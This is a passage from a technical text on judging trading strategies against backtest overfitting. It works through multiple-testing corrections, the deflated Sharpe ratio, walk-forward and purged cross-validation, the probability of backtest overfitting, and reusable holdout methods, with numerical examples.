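A live record has no selection bias if the trader chose the strategy before the record began and didn't later pick that record from several. Luck still affects it, usually a lot. A record's t-statistic is its annualized Sharpe ratio times the square root of its length in years, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2/0.6)², or about 11 years, before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. Even then, the chance that its actual t-statistic is above 2 is only about 50%, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many years.

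| True Sharpe ratio | Years until expected t = 2 | Years for an 80% chance of t above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.31 | 42 | 84 |

The median bank strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in its backtest but 0.31 in live trading. Confirming a ratio of 1.20 could be expected to take under three years of live trading, whereas confirming one of 0.31 would take four decades.

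Quantopian required at least six months of out-of-sample data, which Wiecki called "rather arbitrary". Over six months, a worthless strategy has a 24% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has the same chance of returning less than the risk-free rate. Running many live trials and keeping the best one brings back selection bias. The best of 20 independent worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 over six months, by the formula for the expected maximum.

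A short live trial is more useful for exposing a large exaggeration than a small one. If a backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 and the true ratio is zero, the live result should be two standard errors below the backtest after about eight months. If the backtest shows 0.8 and the true ratio is 0.4, a shortfall of two standard errors takes 25 years to appear.

Live trading can also reveal errors in the simulation fairly quickly. A trader can run the backtest over the same dates as the live trial and compare the returns. Most market movements affect both, so they largely cancel in the comparison. Suppose the simulation omits costs of 2% a year, and the difference between live and simulated returns has an annual standard deviation of 1%. After one year, the missing costs should put live returns about two standard errors below simulated returns, even if it would take decades to establish that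 the strategy makes money. A small trial can still miss the costs that arise when larger orders move the price.

A strategy's edge may also shrink while investors wait for a longer record. If competition halved a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 after five years, the expected t-statistic would take about 34 years to reach 2, instead of 11.

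## Counting the trials and deflating the result

Researchers who know how many strategies they tried can correct the winner's score for luck. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record every trial, including the failures.
2. Estimate how many of the trials were independent.
3. Choose which kind of error to limit, and how strictly.
4. Correct the winner's significance level or its Sharpe ratio.
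5. Report the corrected result with the number of trials and the choices behind it.

A strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns has a t-statistic of 1.5 × √5, or 3.35, which is strong evidence if it was the only strategy tested. If it was the best of 100, the standard corrections for multiple testing mostly leave it short of significance.

A record of the trials, or trial ledger, is most reliable when software writes it. In Gencay's system, a single program evaluates and logs every candidate that the AI agents compose, so the agents can't score a candidate without it being recorded. Gencay left out the strategies he had planted as demonstrations, because their extreme Sharpe ratios would have distorted the correction for the others. A good ledger also keeps each candidate's full series of returns, since some corrections depend on how closely the candidates'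 returns moved together.

### Two kinds of error rate

A p-value is the probability that a worthless strategy would score at least as well as the one tested by luck. At the usual 5% cutoff, about five of every 100 worthless strategies will pass. Corrections for multiple testing limit either the probability that even one worthless strategy passes (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of worthless strategies among those that pass (the false discovery rate).

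Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, compare three corrections for the number of tests on six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Without correction, five of the strategies pass at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The smallest becomes 0.03 and the next 0.054, so only one strategy passes.

Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, the next by four and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The results are 0.03, 0.045 and 0.051, so two strategies pass. Holm's method limits the family-wise error rate just as Bonferroni does, and it never passes fewer strategies.

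The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method (BHY) limits the false discovery rate. With M tests, it multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by M × c(M) / i, where c(M) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The strategy with the largest i for which the result is at most 0.05 passes, along with every strategy that has a smaller p-value. Here c(6) is 2.45, and the fourth p-value becomes 0.0135 × 6 × 2.45 / 4, or 0.0496, so four strategies pass. The factor c(M) keeps the method valid however the tests are correlated. Benjamini and Hochberg's original version omits it and is valid when the tests are independent or positively related.

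Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance. They think controlling the family-wise error rate suits something like a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, whereas an asset manager can tolerate some false discoveries. That makes sense for a firm that runs dozens of strategies at once. Someone who plans to put all their money into the single best strategy has more reason to limit the family-wise error rate.

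### The haircut and the t > 3 hurdle

Harvey and Liu also convert the corrected p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. If N independent trials have no skill, the probability that at least one does as well as the winner is

p_corrected = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The "haircut" Sharpe ratio is the ratio that would give the same p-value in a single test as the p-value corrected for the number of trials. If the best of 100 trials has a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, its p-value is 0.0008 before correction and about 0.077 after. A single test with the corrected p-value would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, so the haircut is 47%.

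The size of the haircut depends mainly on the t-statistic. Harvey and Liu apply the haircut to a strategy that buys stocks with high earnings relative to their price, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 and a t-statistic of 3.0. Its haircut is 27% for 10 trials and 62% for 100. A strategy that buys low-risk stocks and shorts high-risk ones had a Sharpe ratio of 0.78 and a t-statistic of 7.3, and its haircut is only 9% for 100 trials.

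Harvey and Liu therefore call the rule of halving every backtested Sharpe ratio a serious mistake. They find it too lenient for ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for ratios above 1.0, which lose at most 25% in their calculations. These figures can't hold for short records, though, since a ratio of 1.5 over five years loses 47%.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu use the same kind of calculation to recommend a t-statistic above 3. With 300 tests, Harvey and Liu's figures imply a hurdle of about 3.8 under Bonferroni and 3.3 under BHY. For a strategy with 10% annual volatility and 20 years of monthly data, BHY raises the annual return needed to be significant from 4.4% to 7.4%. A fixed hurdle of 3 is only a convention for research on published factors. If a computer search tries a million independent rules, a rule it finds would need a t-statistic of about 5.5 under Bonferroni.

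### Bootstrap tests for correlated strategies

Bonferroni's correction accounts for the number of tests but not for how similar they are. If 100 strategies are near copies of each other, testing them all is roughly the same as testing one, so a t-statistic of 1.6 would be enough in a one-sided test at 5%. Bonferroni would still require 3.3. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) notes that corrections designed for the worst case often miss real effects for this reason.

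The economist Halbert White's reality check estimates the effect of correlation from the returns themselves, by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data at random with replacement:

1. Compute each strategy's average return above a benchmark and note the highest.
2. Draw a random sample of days, using the same days for every strategy, so that strategies that moved together still do.
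3. Compute each strategy's average in the new sample and subtract its original average. This removes any real edge and leaves only luck.
4. Note the highest result, and repeat thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of samples in which the best result from luck alone is higher than the winning strategy's actual result. Researchers build each sample from blocks of consecutive days because returns on neighboring days can be related.

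White's test can become too strict when a search includes many bad, volatile strategies. It treats each one as if its true return equaled the benchmark's, which overstates how well bad strategies could do by luck and raises the result the best strategy needs to pass. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each result by its standard error and discounting strategies that did clearly worse than the benchmark.

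Both tests check only whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method identifies which strategies beat it. The method accepts every strategy above a threshold, removes those strategies, recomputes a lower threshold from the rest, and repeats until no more pass.

These tests are the best choice when the researcher has kept the returns of every trial. They don't require an estimate of the number of independent trials, but a list of scores isn't enough to run them.

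### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, give a formula that needs only the winner's returns, the number of trials and the spread of their scores. SR₀ is the best score to expect by luck:

SR₀ = s × K(N)

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1) SR²) )

Here, s is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, K(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and T is the number of returns. The skewness γ₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ measures how often extreme returns occur. Normal returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

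Suppose the 100 trials behind the ratio of 1.5 had Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the winner's returns are normal. The calculation goes as follows:

- The formula uses ratios per day, so divide by √252. SR is 0.0945 and s is 0.0315.
- K(100) is 2.53, so the threshold SR₀ is 0.0797 a day, or about 1.27 a year.
- Five years have about 1,260 trading days. The numerator is (0.0945 − 0.0797) × √1,259, or about 0.525, and the denominator is about 1.002.
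- The deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.524), or about 0.70.

The same formula gives 0.9996 with a threshold of zero, which is appropriate for a single trial. Researchers usually require at least 0.95, so the strategy would pass if it were the only one tried, but it fails as the best of 100.

A common mistake is to enter annualized Sharpe ratios with T counted in days. The documentation for *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a function in the Python library fynance, warns that this pushes the result to about 1. In this example, the mistake would raise the result from 0.70 to more than 0.99999.

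| Case | Threshold per year | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials, standard deviation 0.5, normal returns | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 10 trials | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 trials | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 trials | 1.93 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation of trials 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation of trials 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Skewness −3 and kurtosis 10 | 1.27 | 0.68 |

The spread of the trials' scores matters as much as the number of trials. Halving the spread lets the strategy pass, while raising it by half lowers the probability about as much as trying 10,000 strategies instead of 100. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, a 2026 case study of trading Pepsi against Coca-Cola shares, the best of 901 versions had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.28. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was still 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a score exactly at the threshold would receive. This suggests that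 the versions had similar scores and the threshold was low.

Skewness has little effect here because it only widens the margin of error, and this strategy's ratio was close to the threshold. It matters more when the formula's result is near the passing mark. The tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) uses the example of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, chosen from 100 trials whose ratios had a variance of 0.5. The formula gives 0.94 if the strategy's returns are normal and 0.90 if they have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

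### What the probability means, and the 2026 revision

A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.70 estimates how likely the strategy's true ratio is to be above 1.27. It is not the probability that the strategy will make money, since a strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would miss that threshold and still be well worth having. It also differs from the probability that all 100 trials would score below the winner's 1.5 by luck alone. If the trials are independent normal draws with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, that probability is Φ(3)^100, or 0.87.

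The two figures differ because the 2014 formula divides by the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio, about 0.45 a year. The highest of 100 ratios varies less from one search to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The original formula is therefore stricter than its 0.95 threshold suggests. The highest ratio would have to be about 2.0 to reach 0.95, and luck alone would produce one that high in only 0.3% of searches.

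López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd revised the method in March 2026. According to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a guide to implementing the revision, the new version divides by the standard deviation of the maximum. That would raise the example's result from 0.70 to about 0.86, close to the direct calculation, and the ratio needed to pass would fall from 2.0 to about 1.6. This looks like an improvement, but deflated ratios from the two versions aren't comparable.

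The revision also allows for serial correlation, the tendency of one period's return to resemble the last. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026) derives an approximate formula for a Sharpe ratio's standard error when returns are both serially correlated and non-normal. In the guide's example, a hedge fund has 24 monthly returns, a monthly ratio of 0.46, strong negative skewness and a serial correlation of 0.2. The ratio's standard error is 0.38; it would be 0.21 if the returns were independent and normal. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to markets in which volatile days come in clusters.

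### How many trials were independent?

Some researchers estimate the effective number of trials by grouping strategies with similar returns and counting each group once. Others use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how many separate sources of variation the strategies contain. If 100 strategies are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is one, but if they are identical, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero.

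The method used to estimate the effective number of trials can change whether a strategy passes the test. Suppose 100 strategies all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. One common formula, N² divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, gives about four effective trials. But the expected best score is √(1 − 0.5), or about 71%, of what it would be for 100 independent trials, which is the expected best score from about 16 independent trials.

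Researchers can also mistakenly correct for the same correlation twice. Correlated strategies have similar scores, so the measured spread s is already smaller. Over five years, 100 worthless strategies with pairwise correlations of 0.5 would have a spread of about 0.32. Using all 100 trials gives a threshold of 0.80, which is correct here. Using four effective trials with the same spread gives 0.33, which is far too low.

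A smaller count is appropriate when the trials are near duplicates of a few unrelated ideas. A hundred trials made up of ten copies each of ten ideas have about the same spread as ten separate strategies, and only ten chances to be lucky. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes a commercial platform that estimates the effective number of trials from the strategies' settings. Using settings is less direct than using returns, because two very different settings can lead to the same trades. Anyone who reports an effective number should also report the raw count and the result it would give.

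### A search with a complete ledger

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, which tested whether AI models that read company news could trade stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They fixed their strategies in advance, chose models and settings on data from 2025, and kept a ledger of every variant from the first analysis onward. The ledger held 545 trials when they evaluated the strategies on data from January to July 2026.

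Most of these trials were scored on forecasting accuracy, not Sharpe ratio, so the researchers could not use the spread of the trials' scores. They used the theoretical sampling error of a Sharpe ratio instead. With 139 daily returns, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or more than 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came close to it. The strategy with the highest deflated Sharpe ratio, 0.024, held one stock long and one short on a handful of days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs.

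A count of 545 is probably too high for this test. Most of the trials were used to choose filters and models on the 2025 data, so they gave the strategies no extra chances to be lucky in 2026. Counting only the 12 strategies in the main results lowers the threshold to about 2.2 and raises the best deflated ratio to about 0.3. Even without any deflation, the probability that the best strategy's true ratio is above zero would be only about 0.87, because seven months is too short to rule out luck as the reason for an observed ratio of 1.5. The strategies fail the test under any reasonable count, and nearly all of them lost money after costs.

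The ledger was more informative about the later exploratory work, which brought the total to 1,620 trials. Some of the patterns Dehkordi and colleagues found had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 in the last quarter of 2025. Over the quarter's 59 trading days, the best of 1,620 independent worthless strategies would be expected to have a ratio of about 7. Many of the logged trials weren't strategies, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but a ratio of 6.8 still means little after such a search. On the 2026 data, all of these patterns lost money after costs.

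### When the count is missing

All of these corrections need a full count of the trials, but researchers may not know which ones to include. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether to penalize an analyst for tests that other people ran on the same data, and whether anyone can design a strategy without already knowing some financial history.

A reader who doubts the stated count can calculate how many trials would overturn the result. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.73 over 109 months for a machine-learning strategy, and deflates it for only five trials. Five would be too few if the developers tried many versions of the model, but by the 2014 formula, the deflated ratio would stay above 0.95 up to about ten million independent trials. Luck in the search is therefore a poor explanation for this result, and a skeptic should look for errors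 in the simulation. By contrast, the strategy with a ratio of 1.5 over five years passes with nine trials and fails with ten, so a reader has to trust the ledger completely.

*How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2019) models the researcher's behavior instead of counting trials. It assumes the strategy has a real edge and the firm accepts only backtests above some minimum Sharpe ratio. If the first backtest falls short, the researcher keeps adjusting the strategy until it passes, and each adjustment fits noise and makes future returns slightly worse. For true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 and a minimum of 0.7, the backtest overstates later performance by a factor of about two.

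That supports the halving rule that Harvey and Liu reject, but only for this kind of strategy. Rej and colleagues assume that the idea works, so their discount can't show that an idea is worthless. In their model, a longer backtest doesn't remove the problem, because the researcher keeps adjusting the strategy until it passes.

### Missed strategies and the Bayesian alternative

A higher cutoff also rejects more real strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has an expected t-statistic of 3.2 after ten years. It has an 89% chance of passing a cutoff of 1.96, but only a 44% chance of passing the BHY cutoff for 300 tests and 27% for Bonferroni's. Only more data or fewer trials can reduce both false discoveries and missed strategies.

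Bayesian critics argue that the right bar depends on how common real strategies are. If a fraction π of the strategies tested are real, a test with significance level α and power w (the chance that a real strategy passes) gives

share of passing strategies that are false = α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + wπ)

The guide to the 2026 revision gives an example with a 5% significance level and a power of 0.59. If one strategy in ten is real, 43% of those that pass are false. If one in twenty is real, 62% of those that pass are false. This method doesn't require a count of the trials, which helps when nobody kept one, but the user has to guess π, the share of strategies that are real.

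Shrinkage estimates how good the winner is, instead of deciding whether it passes. For the James–Stein estimator, which did best in Pav's simulations, the formula is:

estimate = average + (1 − noise variance / variance of the scores) × (best score − average)

This version leaves out a small adjustment for the number of trials. If the bracket is negative, the estimator replaces it with zero. Over five years, the noise variance is 0.2. If the 100 trials average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate for a winner with a score of 1.5 is about 0.3.

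If the standard deviation of the trials rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the deflated ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.19, but the James–Stein estimate rises from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The deflated ratio treats the extra spread as luck. Luck can account for a standard deviation of only about 0.45 over five years, so the James–Stein estimator treats the extra spread as real differences between the strategies.

James–Stein is better justified when the noise estimate is right and true skill varies fairly smoothly across the trials. If the extra spread comes from a few terrible candidates, it is little evidence about the winner's skill, and both methods can mislead. Using the theoretical sampling error in the deflated ratio, as Dehkordi and colleagues did, at least prevents bad candidates from raising the threshold. Pav found that subtracting the expected maximum beat James–Stein when strategies fell into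 two groups, one good and one bad. He cautioned that his simulations covered only a handful of cases.

Deciding whether to trade a strategy requires both an estimate of how well it performs and some protection against false discoveries, so a report should give the shrunken Sharpe ratio alongside the deflated one. The deflated ratio also ranks failed strategies poorly. Among the 359,062 backtests that Santoni and colleagues examined, between 60% and 95% of deflated ratios appeared as exactly zero, depending on the type of strategy.

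In the simulated markets, the deflated ratio ranked a real strategy above a worthless one 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% for a score that ignored the number of trials. Such a small difference is to be expected if the searches were of similar size, because subtracting the same threshold from every score leaves their order unchanged. Counting trials mainly helps to decide whether a search's winner passes, and to compare winners from searches of different sizes.

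Evidence from real markets is weaker. Santoni and colleagues combined the deflated ratio with four other checks into a single grade and tested it once on market data they had not used to develop it. The grade's rank correlation with later performance was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. Few of the strategies in that test seemed to have any real edge, so even a good grade would have had little to detect.

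## Testing strategies on data the search has not used

The previous section's corrections for luck require a full count of the trials. Data the search has not used can test a strategy without that count, because luck in the search data doesn't carry over to it. But a market has only one history, so the search can't use any year a researcher reserves for testing. Researchers can divide that history in several ways, and the stricter ways yield more tests.

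### A single held-out period

The simplest method is to hold out part of the historical data, usually the most recent part. Researchers search the rest for the best strategy, then test the winner once on the held-out data. If market conditions haven't changed, the winner's score on the held-out data will on average equal its true score, no matter how many candidates the search tried.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calls holding out data unreliable for backtests. One objection is that the method ignores the number of trials, but this applies only when the researcher tries several candidates on the held-out data. The paper's other objections are stronger. A researcher who remembers the held-out years may design strategies that suit them without looking at the data. Holding out the latest years also keeps the search from using the data probably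 most relevant to the future.

The test is also as imprecise as a short live trial. If a researcher has five years of data and holds out the last one, a worthless strategy has a 16% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1 in the test. Holding out that year also leaves only four years for the search, which raises the expected best Sharpe ratio among 45 worthless strategies from 1.0 to 1.12. Bailey and colleagues cite a recommendation not to use a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

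Selection bias returns if the researcher responds to a failed test by trying another candidate on the same held-out year.

### Walk-forward validation

Walk-forward validation repeats the holdout test over successive periods. The researcher fits the strategy to a window of past data, trades the following period with those settings, then moves the window forward and repeats both steps. The test periods, joined end to end, form one long out-of-sample record. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Robert Pardo, who published it in 1992. The textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* calls it the most common backtest in finance, because it imitates how a trader would run the strategy live.

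An expanding window trains the model on all past data, while a rolling window uses only the most recent stretch, so that conditions that no longer hold drop out. *Continuous Timing Signals for Growth-Defensive Style Allocation* (2026) tried both on one strategy from 2018 to 2026, refitting it every 63 trading days. The expanding window did better, probably because the rolling window of 252 days (about a year) was too short to average out noise. How often the model is refitted matters too. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) also trains its rolling models on 252 days but refits them only five times, and some of its test blocks are over 1,000 days long.

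Walk-forward tests are good at exposing settings that don't last. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, a case study of Pepsi and Coca-Cola shares, chose trading thresholds on two years of data and tested them on the next year, repeating the process for three test years. The Sharpe ratios were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50. The strategy made $13,794 from 12 trades in the first test year, then lost about $3,200 in total over the other two, with one trade in each. The combined ratio of 0.64 is only about 1.1 standard errors above zero over three years, although the case study treats it as evidence of positive performance.

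Walk-forward testing never tests the strategy on the first window, and its early models have little training data. It also provides only one path through history, so a researcher who keeps revising a strategy until its walk-forward result looks good will overfit to that path. Picking the better of the expanding-window and rolling-window results adds another trial.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, proposes running the whole workflow, including the search, on synthetic prices that contain nothing to predict. If the workflow produces significant walk-forward results there, its results on real prices aren't credible either. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) fixes its rules beforehand to limit revision. A strategy must pass in most walk-forward periods, and have no catastrophic result in any, before the researcher may test it on a final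 held-out period.

### Purging and the embargo

K-fold cross-validation uses the whole record for testing. The researcher divides the data into k blocks and tests on each block in turn, after fitting a model to the others. Most of these models therefore learn partly from data that come after their test period, which makes the test less realistic and can leak information about the test outcomes into the training data.

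Suppose a model predicts each day whether a stock will rise over the next five days. The correct answer, or label, for day 100 depends on prices from day 100 to day 105. If the test block starts on day 101, a model trained on day 100 has learned something about prices in the test period. Purging removes every training observation whose label overlaps in time with a test label. An embargo also removes some training observations after the test block, because their inputs, such as a 20-day average price, still reflect the test period.

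For a test block from day 101 to day 120 and an embargo of ten days, the timeline looks like this:

| Days | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–95 | Training | Labels end by day 100 |
| 96–100 | Purged | Labels use prices from days 101–105 |
| 101–120 | Test | |
| 121–125 | Purged | The last test labels use prices from these days |
| 126–135 | Embargoed | Inputs still reflect the test period |
| 136 onward | Training | |

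Walk-forward validation needs only the first gap, since it never trains on data from after the test. Here the gaps remove 20 days of training data per test block, which is little in a ten-year record. If each label covered the next 60 days and the embargo were also 60 days, the gaps would remove 180 days per block.

Researchers can misuse the method by making the gaps too short. The purge has to be as long as the label's horizon, and the embargo has to last as long as the market's or the model's memory. Strategies that hold positions for a long time need extra care. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* warns that positions opened in the training period can carry over into the test, so it also resets the strategy's state at the boundary.

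### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV), which Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2018, holds out several blocks at once and goes through every possible choice of blocks. With ten blocks and two held out at a time, there are 45 divisions, and the researcher fits a new model for each. Every block serves as test data in nine of the divisions, so the researcher can assemble nine complete test histories, or paths. In general, with N blocks and k held out,

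number of paths = (k / N) × number of divisions

Creating more paths requires holding out more blocks for testing, which leaves less data for training. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) holds out eight of ten blocks, which yields 36 paths, but its models train on only about 3.5 years of data on average.

The spread between paths shows how much a model's performance depends on which years it learned from. All the paths cover the same history, so the spread doesn't show how the strategy would do in a different market. For a fixed rule with nothing to fit, the nine paths would be identical, so nine good paths shouldn't be counted as nine independent successes.

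The table compares the methods on a ten-year record, ignoring the small amount of data lost to purging and embargoes. The figures for the walk-forward methods follow from formulas in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), which describes a trade-off among training on plenty of data, testing on the whole record and using only past data.

| Method | Years tested | Average years of training data | Trains on later data? |
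|---|---|---|---|
| Last two years held out | 2 | 8 | No |
| Walk-forward, expanding from two years | 8 | 5.5 | No |
| Walk-forward, rolling two years | 8 | 2 | No |
| Purged cross-validation, ten blocks | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| CPCV, two of ten blocks held out | 10, nine times each | 8 | Yes |

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared walk-forward validation, ordinary and purged k-fold cross-validation, and CPCV on synthetic markets whose true behavior they knew. The markets included price jumps, changing volatility and regime shifts. CPCV was best at preventing overfitting, and walk-forward validation was the weakest, with results that varied more over time. Purged cross-validation did about as well as ordinary cross-validation. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites these results but still uses walk-forward validation, which it calls the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

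CPCV is better for comparing ways of fitting a model, and walk-forward validation is better for estimating what a trader would have earned. CPCV averages over many divisions of the data, so its results should be steadier. But it can test a model on a period earlier than some of its training data. This does no harm in a synthetic market, where the rules stay the same even when the market switches between regimes. Real markets can change permanently, and a model trained on data from 2020 to 2025 may look better in a test on 2019 than any model a trader could have had in 2019.

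### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues developed a related method to test the selection itself. Their probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the strategy with the best in-sample score will fall below the median candidate out of sample. The calculation needs the returns of every trial over the same dates, but it doesn't require refitting any models:

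1. Divide the record into an even number S of equal blocks.
2. Form every division that puts half of the blocks in-sample and the other half out-of-sample.
3. For each division, find the strategy with the best in-sample score.
4. Rank that strategy against all the others on the out-of-sample half.
5. Count the share of divisions in which it falls below the median.

As an example, suppose three strategies had these percentage returns in four blocks, and the researcher picks the one with the highest total return:

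| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | −3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Four blocks allow six divisions:

| In-sample half | In-sample returns of X, Y, Z | Winner | Out-of-sample returns of X, Y, Z | Winner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7, 3, −5 | X | −6, 2, 6 | Last |
| A and C | 1, 2, −1 | Y | 0, 3, 2 | First |
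| A and D | 1, 2, 1 | Y | 0, 3, 0 | First |
| B and C | 0, 3, 0 | Y | 1, 2, 1 | First |
| B and D | 0, 3, 2 | Y | 1, 2, −1 | First |
| C and D | −6, 2, 6 | Z | 7, 3, −5 | Last |

The winner falls below the median in two of the six divisions, so the PBO is 33%. A researcher who held out the second half of the record would have seen only the first row and chosen a strategy that then lost 6%.

Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which allow 12,870 divisions. They convert each rank into a logit, ln(ω / (1 − ω)), where ω is the winner's rank, counted from the bottom, divided by the number of strategies plus one. The PBO is the share of logits at or below zero.

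If all the candidates are independent and worthless, the winner's out-of-sample rank is random and the expected PBO is 50%. Bailey and colleagues calculated a PBO of 55% for seasonal rules they fitted to a random walk. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the PBO fell to 13%. They suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%, but that cutoff would have rejected the real pattern.

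Their other simulations gave more extreme values. With 99 worthless strategies and one whose Sharpe ratio was 1 over 1,000 days, the PBO was between 70% and 80%. When that ratio was 2, the PBO was between 10% and 20%. The first result is above 50% even though one strategy was good, because Bailey and colleagues again made each worthless strategy's returns average exactly zero over the whole period, so a gain in one half meant a loss in the other. Their accuracy tests found that the estimated PBO was off by 2.1 percentage points on average, but these tests used the same adjustment and may not apply to ordinary data.

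The large number of divisions also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error of under half a percentage point for 16 blocks, but their formula assumes that the divisions are independent. Koshiyama and Firoozye point out that the out-of-sample halves overlap heavily. In the example above, the last three divisions swap the two halves of the first three.

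The PBO only compares the candidates with one another, so it can be low even when they all lose money. If three strategies lose 1%, 2% and 3% in every block, the first wins both halves of every division and the PBO is zero. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report a probability of loss, the share of divisions in which the winner loses money out of sample. Conversely, if 100 different strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5, the PBO will be around 50%, although any of them would be worth trading. Like the corrections for luck, the PBO doesn't detect strategies that use future prices.

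The choice of candidates can distort the PBO too. Hiding failed trials biases the ranks. Adding hopeless ones lowers the median, which makes the winner look more reliable. This is a problem for guided searches, where each candidate builds on the results of earlier ones. Bailey and colleagues would include only the final result of each search. Gencay includes every candidate in his automatic trial ledger, which prevents anyone from hiding trials. However, crude early attempts could then make the PBO too low. Reporting the PBO both ways would show whether the choice matters.

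Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for strategies with a low PBO, since the search would then overfit to the PBO itself.

### How a held-out period wears out

Held-out data stop being new once results on them influence what the researcher does next. Suppose a researcher tests 100 uncorrelated, worthless strategies on one held-out year, keeps the 50 or so that made money, and puts equal amounts into each. The best single strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in that year. The combination has an expected ratio of about 5.6, even though its true ratio is zero, because the small lucky gains add up while the noise partly cancels. Deflating the result for 101 trials (the 100 strategies and the combination) would be far too small a correction, because the researcher has in effect chosen from all possible combinations of the strategies.

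Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) with a classifier, a program that sorts examples into two groups. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept the attributes that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. They then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into the classifier. It was right over 63% of the time on the held-out data, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new examples.

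The error is this large because the classifier adds up many small chance correlations. Each chosen attribute has a correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. Adding up 500 attributes gives a total of about 7.6 in the right direction, against noise with a standard deviation of about 22, so the classifier is right 63% of the time. Dwork and colleagues note that ordinary cross-validation doesn't solve the problem if the researcher uses the same data both to choose the attributes and to test the final classifier.

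### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to keep the held-out data behind a program, called Thresholdout, that reveals as little about them as possible. The researcher can use the training data freely but can only ask the program about averages, such as a classifier's accuracy. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
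2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A researcher whose results hold up learns almost nothing about the held-out data except that it agrees with the training data. The noise prevents the researcher from learning and then exploiting the quirks of that particular sample. It comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record.

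The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the true value. The amount of held-out data needed grows quite quickly with the budget but only logarithmically with the number of questions, so a researcher can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

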